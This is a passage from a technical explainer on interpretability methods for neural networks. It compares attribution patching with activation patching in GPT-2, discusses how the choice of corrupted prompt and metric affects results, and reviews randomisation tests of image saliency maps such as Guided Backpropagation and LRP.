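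Transformers contain constants of this sort. The attention weights of a head sum to one, so adding m to its value vector at every position adds exactly m to the weighted average, and a change to the attention layer's output bias can cancel the effect. Keys in GPT-2 need no compensating bias, because adding m to all of a head's keys changes all the attention scores of a given query by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Two models could therefore differ only in their key biases and give the same outputs. Gradient times activation would generally score their keys differently, but attribution patching would score them the same.

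If a component has the same activation in both runs, δ = 0 and its score is zero whatever the gradient. This matches the exact effect of patching it, M(a + 0) − M(a) = 0. A neuron with zero activation on the patched run can still get a nonzero score if it is active on the source run, whereas multiplying by the input always gives a black pixel a score of zero.

A linear metric with two components, M = 0.5a₁ + 2a₂, shows the difference in numbers.

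| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (weight) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Activation on the patched run | 10 | 1 |
| Activation on the source run | 10 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | −2 |

Gradient times input ranks component 1 first, although its activation is the same on both prompts. The metric falls from 7 on the patched run to 5 on the source run, and attribution patching assigns the whole fall to component 2. If component 1's activation were 100 higher on every prompt and the output bias were 50 lower, gradient times input would give component 1 a score of 55, while attribution patching would still give it 0.

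The same defense could apply to the black pixel's score, since replacing black with black also changes nothing. But a researcher can choose what the two prompts have in common, while the image encoding fixes which pixels are zero. Component 1 supplies 5 of the 7 units of the metric on the patched run, and its score of zero means only that this pair of prompts does not vary it, though another pair might.

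### What a random gradient would rank first

δ has a pattern even without a gradient. In the indirect-object example, the two prompts share their first nine tokens, "When John and Mary went to the store,". Activations in GPT-2 depend only on the current and earlier positions, so they are the same in both runs at those nine tokens. Nanda notes that these tokens obviously cannot matter to the comparison. Multiplying δ by any gradient, whether it comes from a trained model or is random, would give them scores of exactly zero and leave nonzero scores only on the last five tokens, much as multiplying any gradient by the input reproduces the outline of an MNIST digit.

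How far could the size of δ determine the rest of the ranking? One can work this out for pure noise. The following is a derivation from an assumption about the gradient, not a measurement. Suppose that every entry of the gradient g is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The score g·δ is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, which gives

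expected absolute score = σ‖δ‖ · √(2/π)

On average, then, the components whose activations differ most would rank first even though the gradient contains no information. A single random draw would not reproduce this order perfectly. If one component's δ is k times as long as another's and their gradients are independent, the first outranks the second with probability (2/π) · arctan(k), which is 70% when k is 2 and 94% when k is 10.

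The same assumption gives the agreement between two rankings made with unrelated random gradients. The logarithm of each absolute score is ln σ + ln‖δ‖ plus a noise term whose variance is π²/8, so across components the correlation between the two sets of log scores is

V / (V + π²/8)

where V is the variance of ln‖δ‖. If one standard deviation of ln‖δ‖ corresponds to a factor of 3 in length, the correlation is 0.49. If it corresponds to a factor of 10, the correlation is 0.81. Finding much the same heads at the top of two lists is therefore weak evidence that the gradient put them there.

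Real gradients are unlikely to have the same σ for every component. Suppose we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. The network computes the same function as before, but the neuron's δ is twice as large and its gradient half as large, so its attribution patching score stays the same. Unlike random noise, a trained network's gradient compensates for such differences in scale. Ranking by ‖δ‖ alone would move this neuron up the list even though its effect on the output hasn't changed.

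Even so, a score dominated by δ is better than one dominated by pixel brightness. A pixel's value is set before the network processes anything, while δ depends on the learned weights of every layer before the component. A large δ shows that the component responds to the changed name, but only the gradient in the score can indicate whether later layers use that response.

A direct check would rank components by ‖δ‖ and see how many of those with large exact effects rank near the top. The ranking takes only two forward passes, but measuring the exact effects requires activation patching, with one forward pass per component. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with other ways of finding important components, including patching them one by one, in random subsets, and in blocks or hierarchies of blocks. Attribution patching outperformed all of them. But none of these methods ranks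 components by the size of δ, so the comparison shows that the product of gradient and difference is informative, but not how much of that information comes from the gradient.

### Large differences make worse estimates

A large δ also makes the linear estimate less reliable. Doubling δ doubles the estimate, ∇M(a)·δ, but roughly quadruples its error, whose leading term is ½δᵀHδ. For example, if M(a) = a − 0.1a² and the patched run is at a = 0, the slope there is 1. A difference of 1 then gives an estimate of 1 and an exact effect of 0.9, a difference of 5 gives 5 and 2.5, and a difference of 10 gives 10 and 0. If three components had these values, ranking them by the estimate would put the one with no effect first.

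*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the test error. Very large activation differences would concentrate the error in this way, but so would a few saturated attention heads, so this figure is not enough to distinguish between the two causes.

Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 Small gives more direct evidence about size. Nanda plotted attribution patching scores against the exact effects for each type of activation on the indirect-object task. The estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and most MLP layers. They were bad for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, although the residual-stream scores still gave a rough idea of where the information went. The comparison covers only one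 small model and one task, and Nanda judged the fit from scatter plots.

Nanda explains the pattern by how much of the residual stream each patch replaces. A head's output is one of many terms in the stream, while patching the stream replaces everything at that position. An early layer's output also makes up a large part of the stream at that depth. The first MLP layer may have a further problem. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, and this layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding, so that later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the token itself. Replacing John's representation with Mary's is then a jump between two of about 50,000 discrete tokens, and Nanda doubts that a straight line between them is a meaningful approximation.

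### LayerNorm in two dimensions

Nanda named LayerNorm as another reason why attribution patching does badly on the residual stream. LayerNorm's only nonlinear step is dividing the vector by its standard deviation. Kramár and colleagues study this step in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length.

Let the patched run's vector be (1, 0) and the source run's (0, 1), so that δ = (−1, 1). Stretching (1, 0) has no effect after the division, so the derivative in that direction is zero. A tiny step at right angles passes through unchanged. The linear estimate therefore drops the −1 in the first coordinate, keeps the +1 in the second, and predicts an output of (1, 1). The true output is (0, 1). If the metric is the first coordinate minus the second, it falls from 1 to −1. The exact effect is therefore −2, but attribution patching gives −1.

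The loss is smaller when the two vectors point in similar directions. Suppose the vectors have equal lengths and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Suppose also that the metric is linear in the normalised vector and takes opposite values on the two runs. Attribution patching then recovers (1 + c)/2 of the exact effect, by the same derivative. This is half for vectors at right angles, as in the example, and 95% when c is 0.9.

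For a single head, the problem mostly disappears. Unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a head's δ has little overlap with the stream unless the two are correlated. If δ is at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long, adding it makes the stream 0.5% longer, so dividing by the old length instead of the new one makes little difference.

Nanda suggests a possible remedy for large patches, which is to treat the normalisation factor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example this is exact, because the estimate becomes the source vector divided by the patched run's length of 1, which is (0, 1). Kramár and colleagues derive the error in general. For a patched vector (1, 0) and a source vector (x, y), the distance between the estimated and true outputs is

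ordinary gradient: √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²))

constant factor: absolute value of √(x² + y²) − 1

| Source vector | Error with the ordinary gradient | Error with a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.105 |

The last row shows a small patch like one a single head would make, and holding the factor constant there multiplies the error by ten. Apart from some cases with x greater than 1, a constant factor helps whenever the angle between the vectors exceeds 60 degrees. It mostly hurts when the vectors are close together. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a constant factor would probably help with residual-stream patches but with almost none of the components they study, though they did not test this on a language model.

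Holding the LayerNorm factor constant also assumes that the model does not compute anything with it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that some neurons do use it. These "confidence neurons", in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, have a roughly uniform effect on all logits. Replacing their activations with average values made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in a version without LayerNorm. Holding the factor constant would hide what such neurons do. The paper also tested direct logit attribution, which holds the final LayerNorm factor constant to estimate each head's direct contribution to a logit. In GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true contribution. However, the paper measured the true contribution by removing a head's entire output, so a swap between two similar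 prompts might give a smaller error.

### Removing LayerNorm did not help

If LayerNorm were the main reason for the bad residual-stream estimates, the estimates should improve in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues made such models by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one block at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. On ordinary text, their version of GPT-2 Small predicts the next token only slightly worse than versions with LayerNorm.

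Baroni and colleagues then compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream before every layer, using 480 indirect-object prompts with different names, places and objects. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce this total. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The comparison model had LayerNorm and had gone through the same number of fine-tuning steps, so the fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have cancelled out a gain. The result covers only one small model and one task, but it is the same task on which Nanda had blamed LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

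One candidate follows from how many things a residual-stream patch changes at once. The stream at a token supplies both the token's key, which affects how much attention later positions pay to it, and its value, which is what they then read. A head's output contains the product of attention weight and value. Suppose that on the patched run a later position gives the token a weight of 0.1 and its value is 0, while the source stream would raise the weight to 0.9 and the value to 1. The product rises from 0 to 0.9. The linear estimate adds up the effects of changing each factor with the other held fixed:

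0.1 × (1 − 0) + 0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.1

Almost all of the effect comes from the attention weight and the value changing together, and no first-order estimate includes that interaction. This is true with or without LayerNorm, and even if the change in the attention weight is estimated perfectly. Patching only the head's key or only its value at that token cannot produce this interaction within the head, because the other factor does not change. Nanda likewise expects trouble with large activations because they contain many features that may interact.

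The activations with the worst estimates are also the fewest. In GPT-2 XL, with a 100-token prompt, patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 4,800 forward passes, and patching the first MLP layer takes another 100. Patching the individual heads takes 120,000. A researcher can therefore often measure the effects of patching the large activations exactly and use the gradient to estimate the effects for heads and neurons, which are far more numerous and where each patch is a smaller step.

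## How much depends on the choice of corrupted prompt and metric?

Attribution patching scores a component by comparing its activations on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, so changing the corrupted prompt can change the score. In vision, integrated gradients similarly depends on a reference image, which the user has to choose.

### Reference images

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a pixel can only be removed by replacing it with another colour, which the network also responds to. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical analogy. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, the difference between the reading and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients multiplies by that difference,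 so it attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a score. In a linear model, integrated gradients gives each pixel its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. A pixel with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.2 scores 0.2 against black (0), −0.3 against mid-grey (0.5) and −0.8 against white (1). Each score is correct for its baseline. The scores for all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), so each baseline x′ gives a different total to divide among them.

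Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, and found a drawback in each.

| Reference | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One constant colour | ignores parts of the object that have this colour |
| The valid image farthest from the original | contains a lot of information about the original, so does not represent absence |
| A blurred copy | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
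| One random image | matches some pixels by chance, which then score near zero |
| An average over many random or training images | replaces the choice of an image with the choice of a distribution |

Sturmfels and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the logit of the right class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Any such test must replace the removed pixels with something, so it has its own reference and may favour methods that use the same one. They do not name a best reference.

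### A prompt as the reference

A corrupted prompt represents a specific alternative rather than the absence of information, so it does not have to be neutral. Heimersheim and Nanda show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of alternative determines which components patching finds. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" would find the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt would find where the model stores the prompt's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would find the components that select which fact to recall.

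Similarly, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but misses those that only detect that the answer is a country.

Attribution patching runs the model only on the clean and corrupted prompts, and both can be ordinary text. Integrated gradients runs the classifier on images partway between the input and a baseline, and these blended images are unlike anything in its training data.

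### One answer instead of another

The metric can add a second contrast, between two answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so an explanation of why it chose one of them mixes many considerations. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That token helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

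Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore subtract the output for an alternative token, the foil, before taking the gradient:

contrastive score of token i = xᵢ · ∇(q(target) − q(foil))

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding, the gradient is with respect to that embedding, and q is the model's output for a candidate word, such as its logit. The token "dog" counts in favour of "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking". The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so any contribution that the token "from" makes equally to both words cancels.

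Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For five grammatical phenomena, they wrote rules to mark the evidence for the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They then checked how well three kinds of score picked out this evidence in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The scores were based on the size of the gradient, gradient times input, and erasing tokens one at a time. Overall, the contrastive versions agreed better with the marked evidence than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. In most cases the advantage of the contrastive versions grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word, as one would expect if ordinary scores concentrate on the last token.

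Yin and Neubig report that, in a separate study, contrastive explanations significantly improved people's ability to guess which of two easily confused words GPT-2 gave a higher probability.

Like other tests against human expectations, the BLiMP test is limited because its rules mark the words a grammarian would use, while a model might predict "themselves" in another way. Contrastive gradient times input also still uses a baseline of zero for the input.

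Attribution patching with a logit difference has a contrast at both ends: one between two prompts and one between two answers.

### Noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much patching results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. One method replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The other keeps the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, so the researcher doesn't need to find a matching prompt. The experiments used activation patching, in the denoising direction, which gives the exact effects that attribution patching estimates. Even a perfect estimate would therefore reproduce the disagreements between the two corruption methods.

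The first task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly stood out when they replaced tokens instead. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, though, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

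On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, they corrupted the repeated name in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, the two methods found different parts of the known circuit:

| Type of head | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the answer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
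| S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which notice the repetition | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name movers, which lower the answer's logit | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement kept this pattern but switched the names. Noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend token replacement wherever a suitable prompt exists.

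Corrupting the prompt with random noise should cause further trouble for attribution patching, though this is an inference rather than a tested result. When estimating the effect of patching clean activations into the corrupted run, the gradient would come from the run that the noise disrupted. The activation difference would include the noise as well as the missing information, and larger differences tend to make the linear estimate worse.

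### Which detail to change

Two realistic corrupted prompts can also give different results. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the repeated name, but almost every technique they tried found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such differences by listing what information patching traces for each change of names. Their clean prompt has the pattern "John and Mary … John", with " Mary" as the answer.

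| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | features of the task itself, such as the fact that a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all relevant components |

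The second and third prompts both make " John" the right continuation. In the second prompt, the answer moves from the second name in the sentence to the first. In the third prompt, the answer is still the second name, so a component that only tracks position should have the same activation in both runs and score zero. A researcher who used only the third prompt could conclude that the model ignores position.

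Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring a model and a wide range of prompt changes for confirming a proposed circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that different corruptions can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

### Choosing the metric

Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiments also show how much the metric matters. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models recall facts at the last token of the subject. To compare metrics, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching MLPs at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

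| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token is over four times as important as the middle ones when the corruption is token replacement and the metric is probability, but less important when the corruption is noise and the metric is the logit difference.

Using probability as the metric can also hide components that work against the correct answer. After token replacement on the indirect-object task, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. No patch can lower that by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as detected. One of the negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, so it was not detected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability started at 0.0005, and both negative name movers were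 detected with the logit difference but not with probability.

Attribution patching handles this case differently. Since the derivative of ln p is 1/p,

∇p = p · ∇ln p

On any one pair of prompts, p is the same for every component, so probability and log probability give the same ranking, and the gradient is not limited by probability's floor at zero. But the estimates can be far from the exact effects. Starting from p = 0.03, a patch that lowers the log probability by 2 has an exact effect of −0.026. Even with a perfect estimate for log probability, the estimate for probability is −0.06, which would make the probability negative. A patch that raises the log probability by 3 has an exact effect of 0.57 and an estimate of 0.09. If a researcher averages scores over many pairs, the factor p also gives most weight to pairs where the answer already had a fairly high probability on the patched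 run.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from its distribution on the clean prompt. Both guides to activation patching describe it as reasonable when the whole output matters. But it fails for attribution patching in the noising direction, which takes the gradient on the clean run. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is zero and every component scores zero, whatever its exact effect. Denoising avoids this problem because it takes the gradient on the corrupted run.

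Both guides favour the logit difference, but it rises both when a patch supports the right answer and when a patch only damages support for the wrong one. In an extreme case given by Nanda, the prompts are symmetric, so the logit difference is −x on the corrupted prompt and x on the clean one. Setting all the logits to zero makes the difference zero, which is halfway between the two, so an intervention that destroys the output would appear to recover 50% of the behaviour.

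Nanda describes a subtler case with the Eiffel Tower as the clean subject, the Colosseum as the corrupted one, and the logit of " Paris" minus that of " Rome" as the metric. The landmarks' names span several tokens, and patching the residual stream at either of two of these positions raises the metric. Nanda speculates that the model recognises one landmark at each position. If so, one patch introduces the Eiffel Tower and the other disrupts recognition of the Colosseum, but the metric rises in both cases. Replacing " Rome" in the metric with a city that neither prompt suggests, such as " Berlin", would help to distinguish the two effects, because lowering the logit of " Rome" would no longer raise the metric.

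A researcher can also score the two answers separately, which in attribution patching takes one backward pass per answer. Subtracting one set of scores from the other gives the scores for the logit difference. The separate scores show whether a component scores high only because it lowers " John". Log probability is less likely to give a high score for damage, but it cannot distinguish a component that favours " Mary" from one that favours names in general. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree.

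### What a score of zero means

A component with a large exact effect can score near zero if the gradient is flat. The exact effect can itself be small if a backup component compensates for the patched one. A component can also correctly score zero because it does the same thing on both prompts.

One example is previous-token heads, which pass information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Both kinds of head belong to the indirect-object circuit. But the relevant previous-token heads operate in the first clause, which is the same in both of Nanda's prompts, so they don't show up in the patching results even though the induction heads rely on their output.

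Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit in which the choice of corrupted prompt can determine whether a necessary component gets a nonzero score. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Both are necessary for the completion. If the corrupted prompt replaces "Nobel" with a random word, the head copies something different and can receive a nonzero score. If the corrupted prompt replaces "Peace" instead, a head that always copies the previous word still copies "Nobel", so it scores zero even though it is just as necessary.

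A zero score therefore supports a claim about a particular contrast, for instance that a head does not carry the information about which name is repeated. Showing that the head plays no part in the behaviour would require varying every input that the behaviour depends on, then replacing the activations of all the supposedly irrelevant components together to see whether the behaviour persists. Researchers can choose another contrast that does vary the component, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

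Even a thorough set of contrasts covers only one kind of prompt. Nanda notes that the original work on the indirect-object circuit was limited to simple sentences of that form, so the circuit's heads might do something completely different in other text.

### Contrasts in recent work

Recent studies corrupt prompts differently for different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across tasks, using log probability as the metric throughout. Its corrupted prompts swap the names in the indirect-object task, substitute a random problem of the same format in arithmetic, and reorder the options in multiple-choice questions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also takes its corrupted arithmetic prompts from unrelated problems, but in a task about matching entities to attributes, it changes only the entity in the final query.

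These choices limit what the circuits can reveal. Two addition problems with different numbers share the instruction to add, so components that only recognise addition will tend to score low. Changing the plus sign to a minus would test them. Reordering the options of a science question changes the letter of the right answer but not the knowledge needed to find it. If the question comes before the options, the activations at its tokens are identical in both runs and score exactly zero. The resulting circuit may explain more about how the model finds the letter of the correct option than about how it knows which option is correct.

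*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, can generate corrupted prompts automatically. Its documentation separates changes that alter the answer, such as swapping an entity, from those that preserve it, such as a paraphrase. Only the first kind is meant for finding circuits, because the second is supposed to carry no useful signal for attribution patching. This default is sensible but has exceptions. Nanda suggests patching from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" to find the components that track position. The answer is still " Mary", but the first two names have swapped places. A patch that carries only the new position of the repeated name into the original prompt should direct the model to the wrong name, so single components can have large effects even though the two complete prompts give the same answer.

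For many behaviours, finding any good pair of clean and corrupted prompts is the harder problem. Activations must line up position by position, so the two prompts usually need the same number of tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes aligned pairs as feasible to construct for templated tasks but substantially harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. It therefore argues for attribution methods that need no corrupted prompt. Such methods give up the control that a second prompt provides.

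## What did the randomisation tests on image saliency maps show?

Adebayo and colleagues tested image saliency maps with a control on the model, whereas the second prompt in attribution patching is a control on the input. They computed a map of an image for a trained network, then for one with random weights or one trained on random labels, and measured how similar the two maps were. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

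### Random weights and permuted labels

The weight test has two versions. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, replacing each layer's weights with random numbers until the whole network is random. The layer-by-layer version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Because the shuffled labels had no relation to the images, the network could only memorise them. It reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains how a network diagnoses patients from CT scans, for example, it should look different after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

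The weight tests used an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The researchers randomised the Inception network in 17 steps. The label tests used the smaller networks.

The tests covered several methods besides the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided Backpropagation is an ordinary backward pass that also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. GradCAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose units still correspond to regions of the image. It averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps, sums the feature maps weighted by these averages, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

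Adebayo and colleagues compared maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' absolute scores
- the rank correlation of their signed scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps

To calibrate these measures, they compared random noise with maps from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. All four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero, so a value near zero means two maps are no more alike than a map and noise.

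### Which methods passed

The weight tests had three kinds of outcome.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | pass |
| GradCAM | changes | pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | does not change | fail |
| Guided GradCAM | does not change | fail |
| Gradient times input | still looks like the image, but signed rank correlation falls to about zero | depends on the measure |
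| Integrated gradients | still looks like the image, but signed rank correlation falls to about zero | depends on the measure |

Randomising single layers gave results that matched the cascade's. Guided Backpropagation also failed on an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The map it produced for the network with completely random weights was virtually indistinguishable from the one for the trained network.

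GradCAM passed, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two guided methods, perhaps because coarse heat maps share so much smooth area.

In the label test, the gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. GradCAM's maps changed too. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone shown only the map from the network trained on random labels might well have found it plausible. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign, but the digit was still clearly recognisable.

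### Signed and absolute scores

A score's sign shows whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Comparing signed scores can therefore give a very different result from comparing absolute values. Suppose that, for a made-up image of four pixels, the trained network's gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the random network's are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The absolute values are identical, but the signs differ at two of the four pixels.

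| Pixel value | Gradient times input, trained network | Gradient times input, random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute scores and −0.2 for the signed ones. A plot of absolute scores would be identical for the two networks, even though the brightest pixel is evidence for the class in one and against it in the other. The similarity comes from the input, as it did when Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers.

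Whether integrated gradients failed the tests therefore depends on whether one keeps the signs of its attributions. On Inception v3, its signed rank correlation fell at a similar rate to that of the plain gradient, which passed. Sundararajan and Taly also argued in a 2018 note that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs. But people commonly display these maps without the signs, and a viewer can then easily mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

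*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for weather and climate models, separates the two sources of similarity more carefully. It randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps and with the input. As controls, it compares the random models' maps with one another and with the input.

### Edge detectors and recovered images

The guided maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that people expect to matter, so people can mistake a map of edges for an explanation.

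Adebayo and colleagues used a small network to show how a convolution can produce such maps. The network slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at positions where the ReLU is active. In a region of uniform brightness, the ReLU is active either at every position or at none, so the gradient can change only where the brightness does.

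In a one-dimensional version, a row of pixels has values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and a filter computes each pixel minus twice its right-hand neighbour. The five results are −5, −5, 3, −1 and −1, and only the 3 gets through the ReLU. The gradient is therefore 0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0. It is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge, even though the filter was chosen arbitrarily.

This explains how an untrained network can produce a sensible-looking map, but not why Guided Backpropagation failed while the gradient passed, because here the gradient also detects the edge. That difference does appear in networks with many filters. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that when such a network is convolutional, with one hidden layer and random weights, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the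 input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain, while the plain gradient gives random noise.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single patch of the image:

1. Each random filter is a vector, and its ReLU is active if its dot product with the patch is positive. Both methods discard the inactive filters.
2. The remaining filters all lean towards the patch. In every direction at right angles to it they are as often positive as negative, so with enough filters their average points along the patch.
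3. The plain gradient multiplies each remaining filter by its outgoing weight. Half of these weights are negative, so the filters cancel and leave noise.
4. Guided Backpropagation discards the filters with negative outgoing weights. The rest add up to a multiple of the patch, and all the patches together make up the image.

Small filters need few copies for this to work. For a 3×3 filter on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most a few thousand copies would bring the error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks and saw the same behaviour in a trained one. On a picture of a tabby cat, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for randomly chosen classes as for the predicted class, while the plain gradient changed greatly.

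### Backward rules that forget the last layers

Other methods change the backward pass differently and lose information about the later layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one class, divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. A popular variant counts only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that, apart from some special cases, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector towards the same direction.

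Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units and divides the scores with the matrix

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. An explanation for "cat" starts from (1, 0) and one for "dog" from (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Explanation for "cat" | Explanation for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

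After four layers, the two explanations are almost the same. Randomising the last layer would change little except the overall size of the scores, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts. Normalising the map for display removes the difference in size.

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images each. Of the methods they examined that modify the backward rules, only DeepLIFT passed. Most variants of LRP failed, as did Guided Backpropagation and five related methods. The plain gradient and gradient times input do not have this problem, because their matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative contributions affect each other, and it failed when the researchers removed this interaction. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) derives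 similar results from milder assumptions that also cover Guided Backpropagation, to which the matrix theorem does not apply.

### When the object fills the picture

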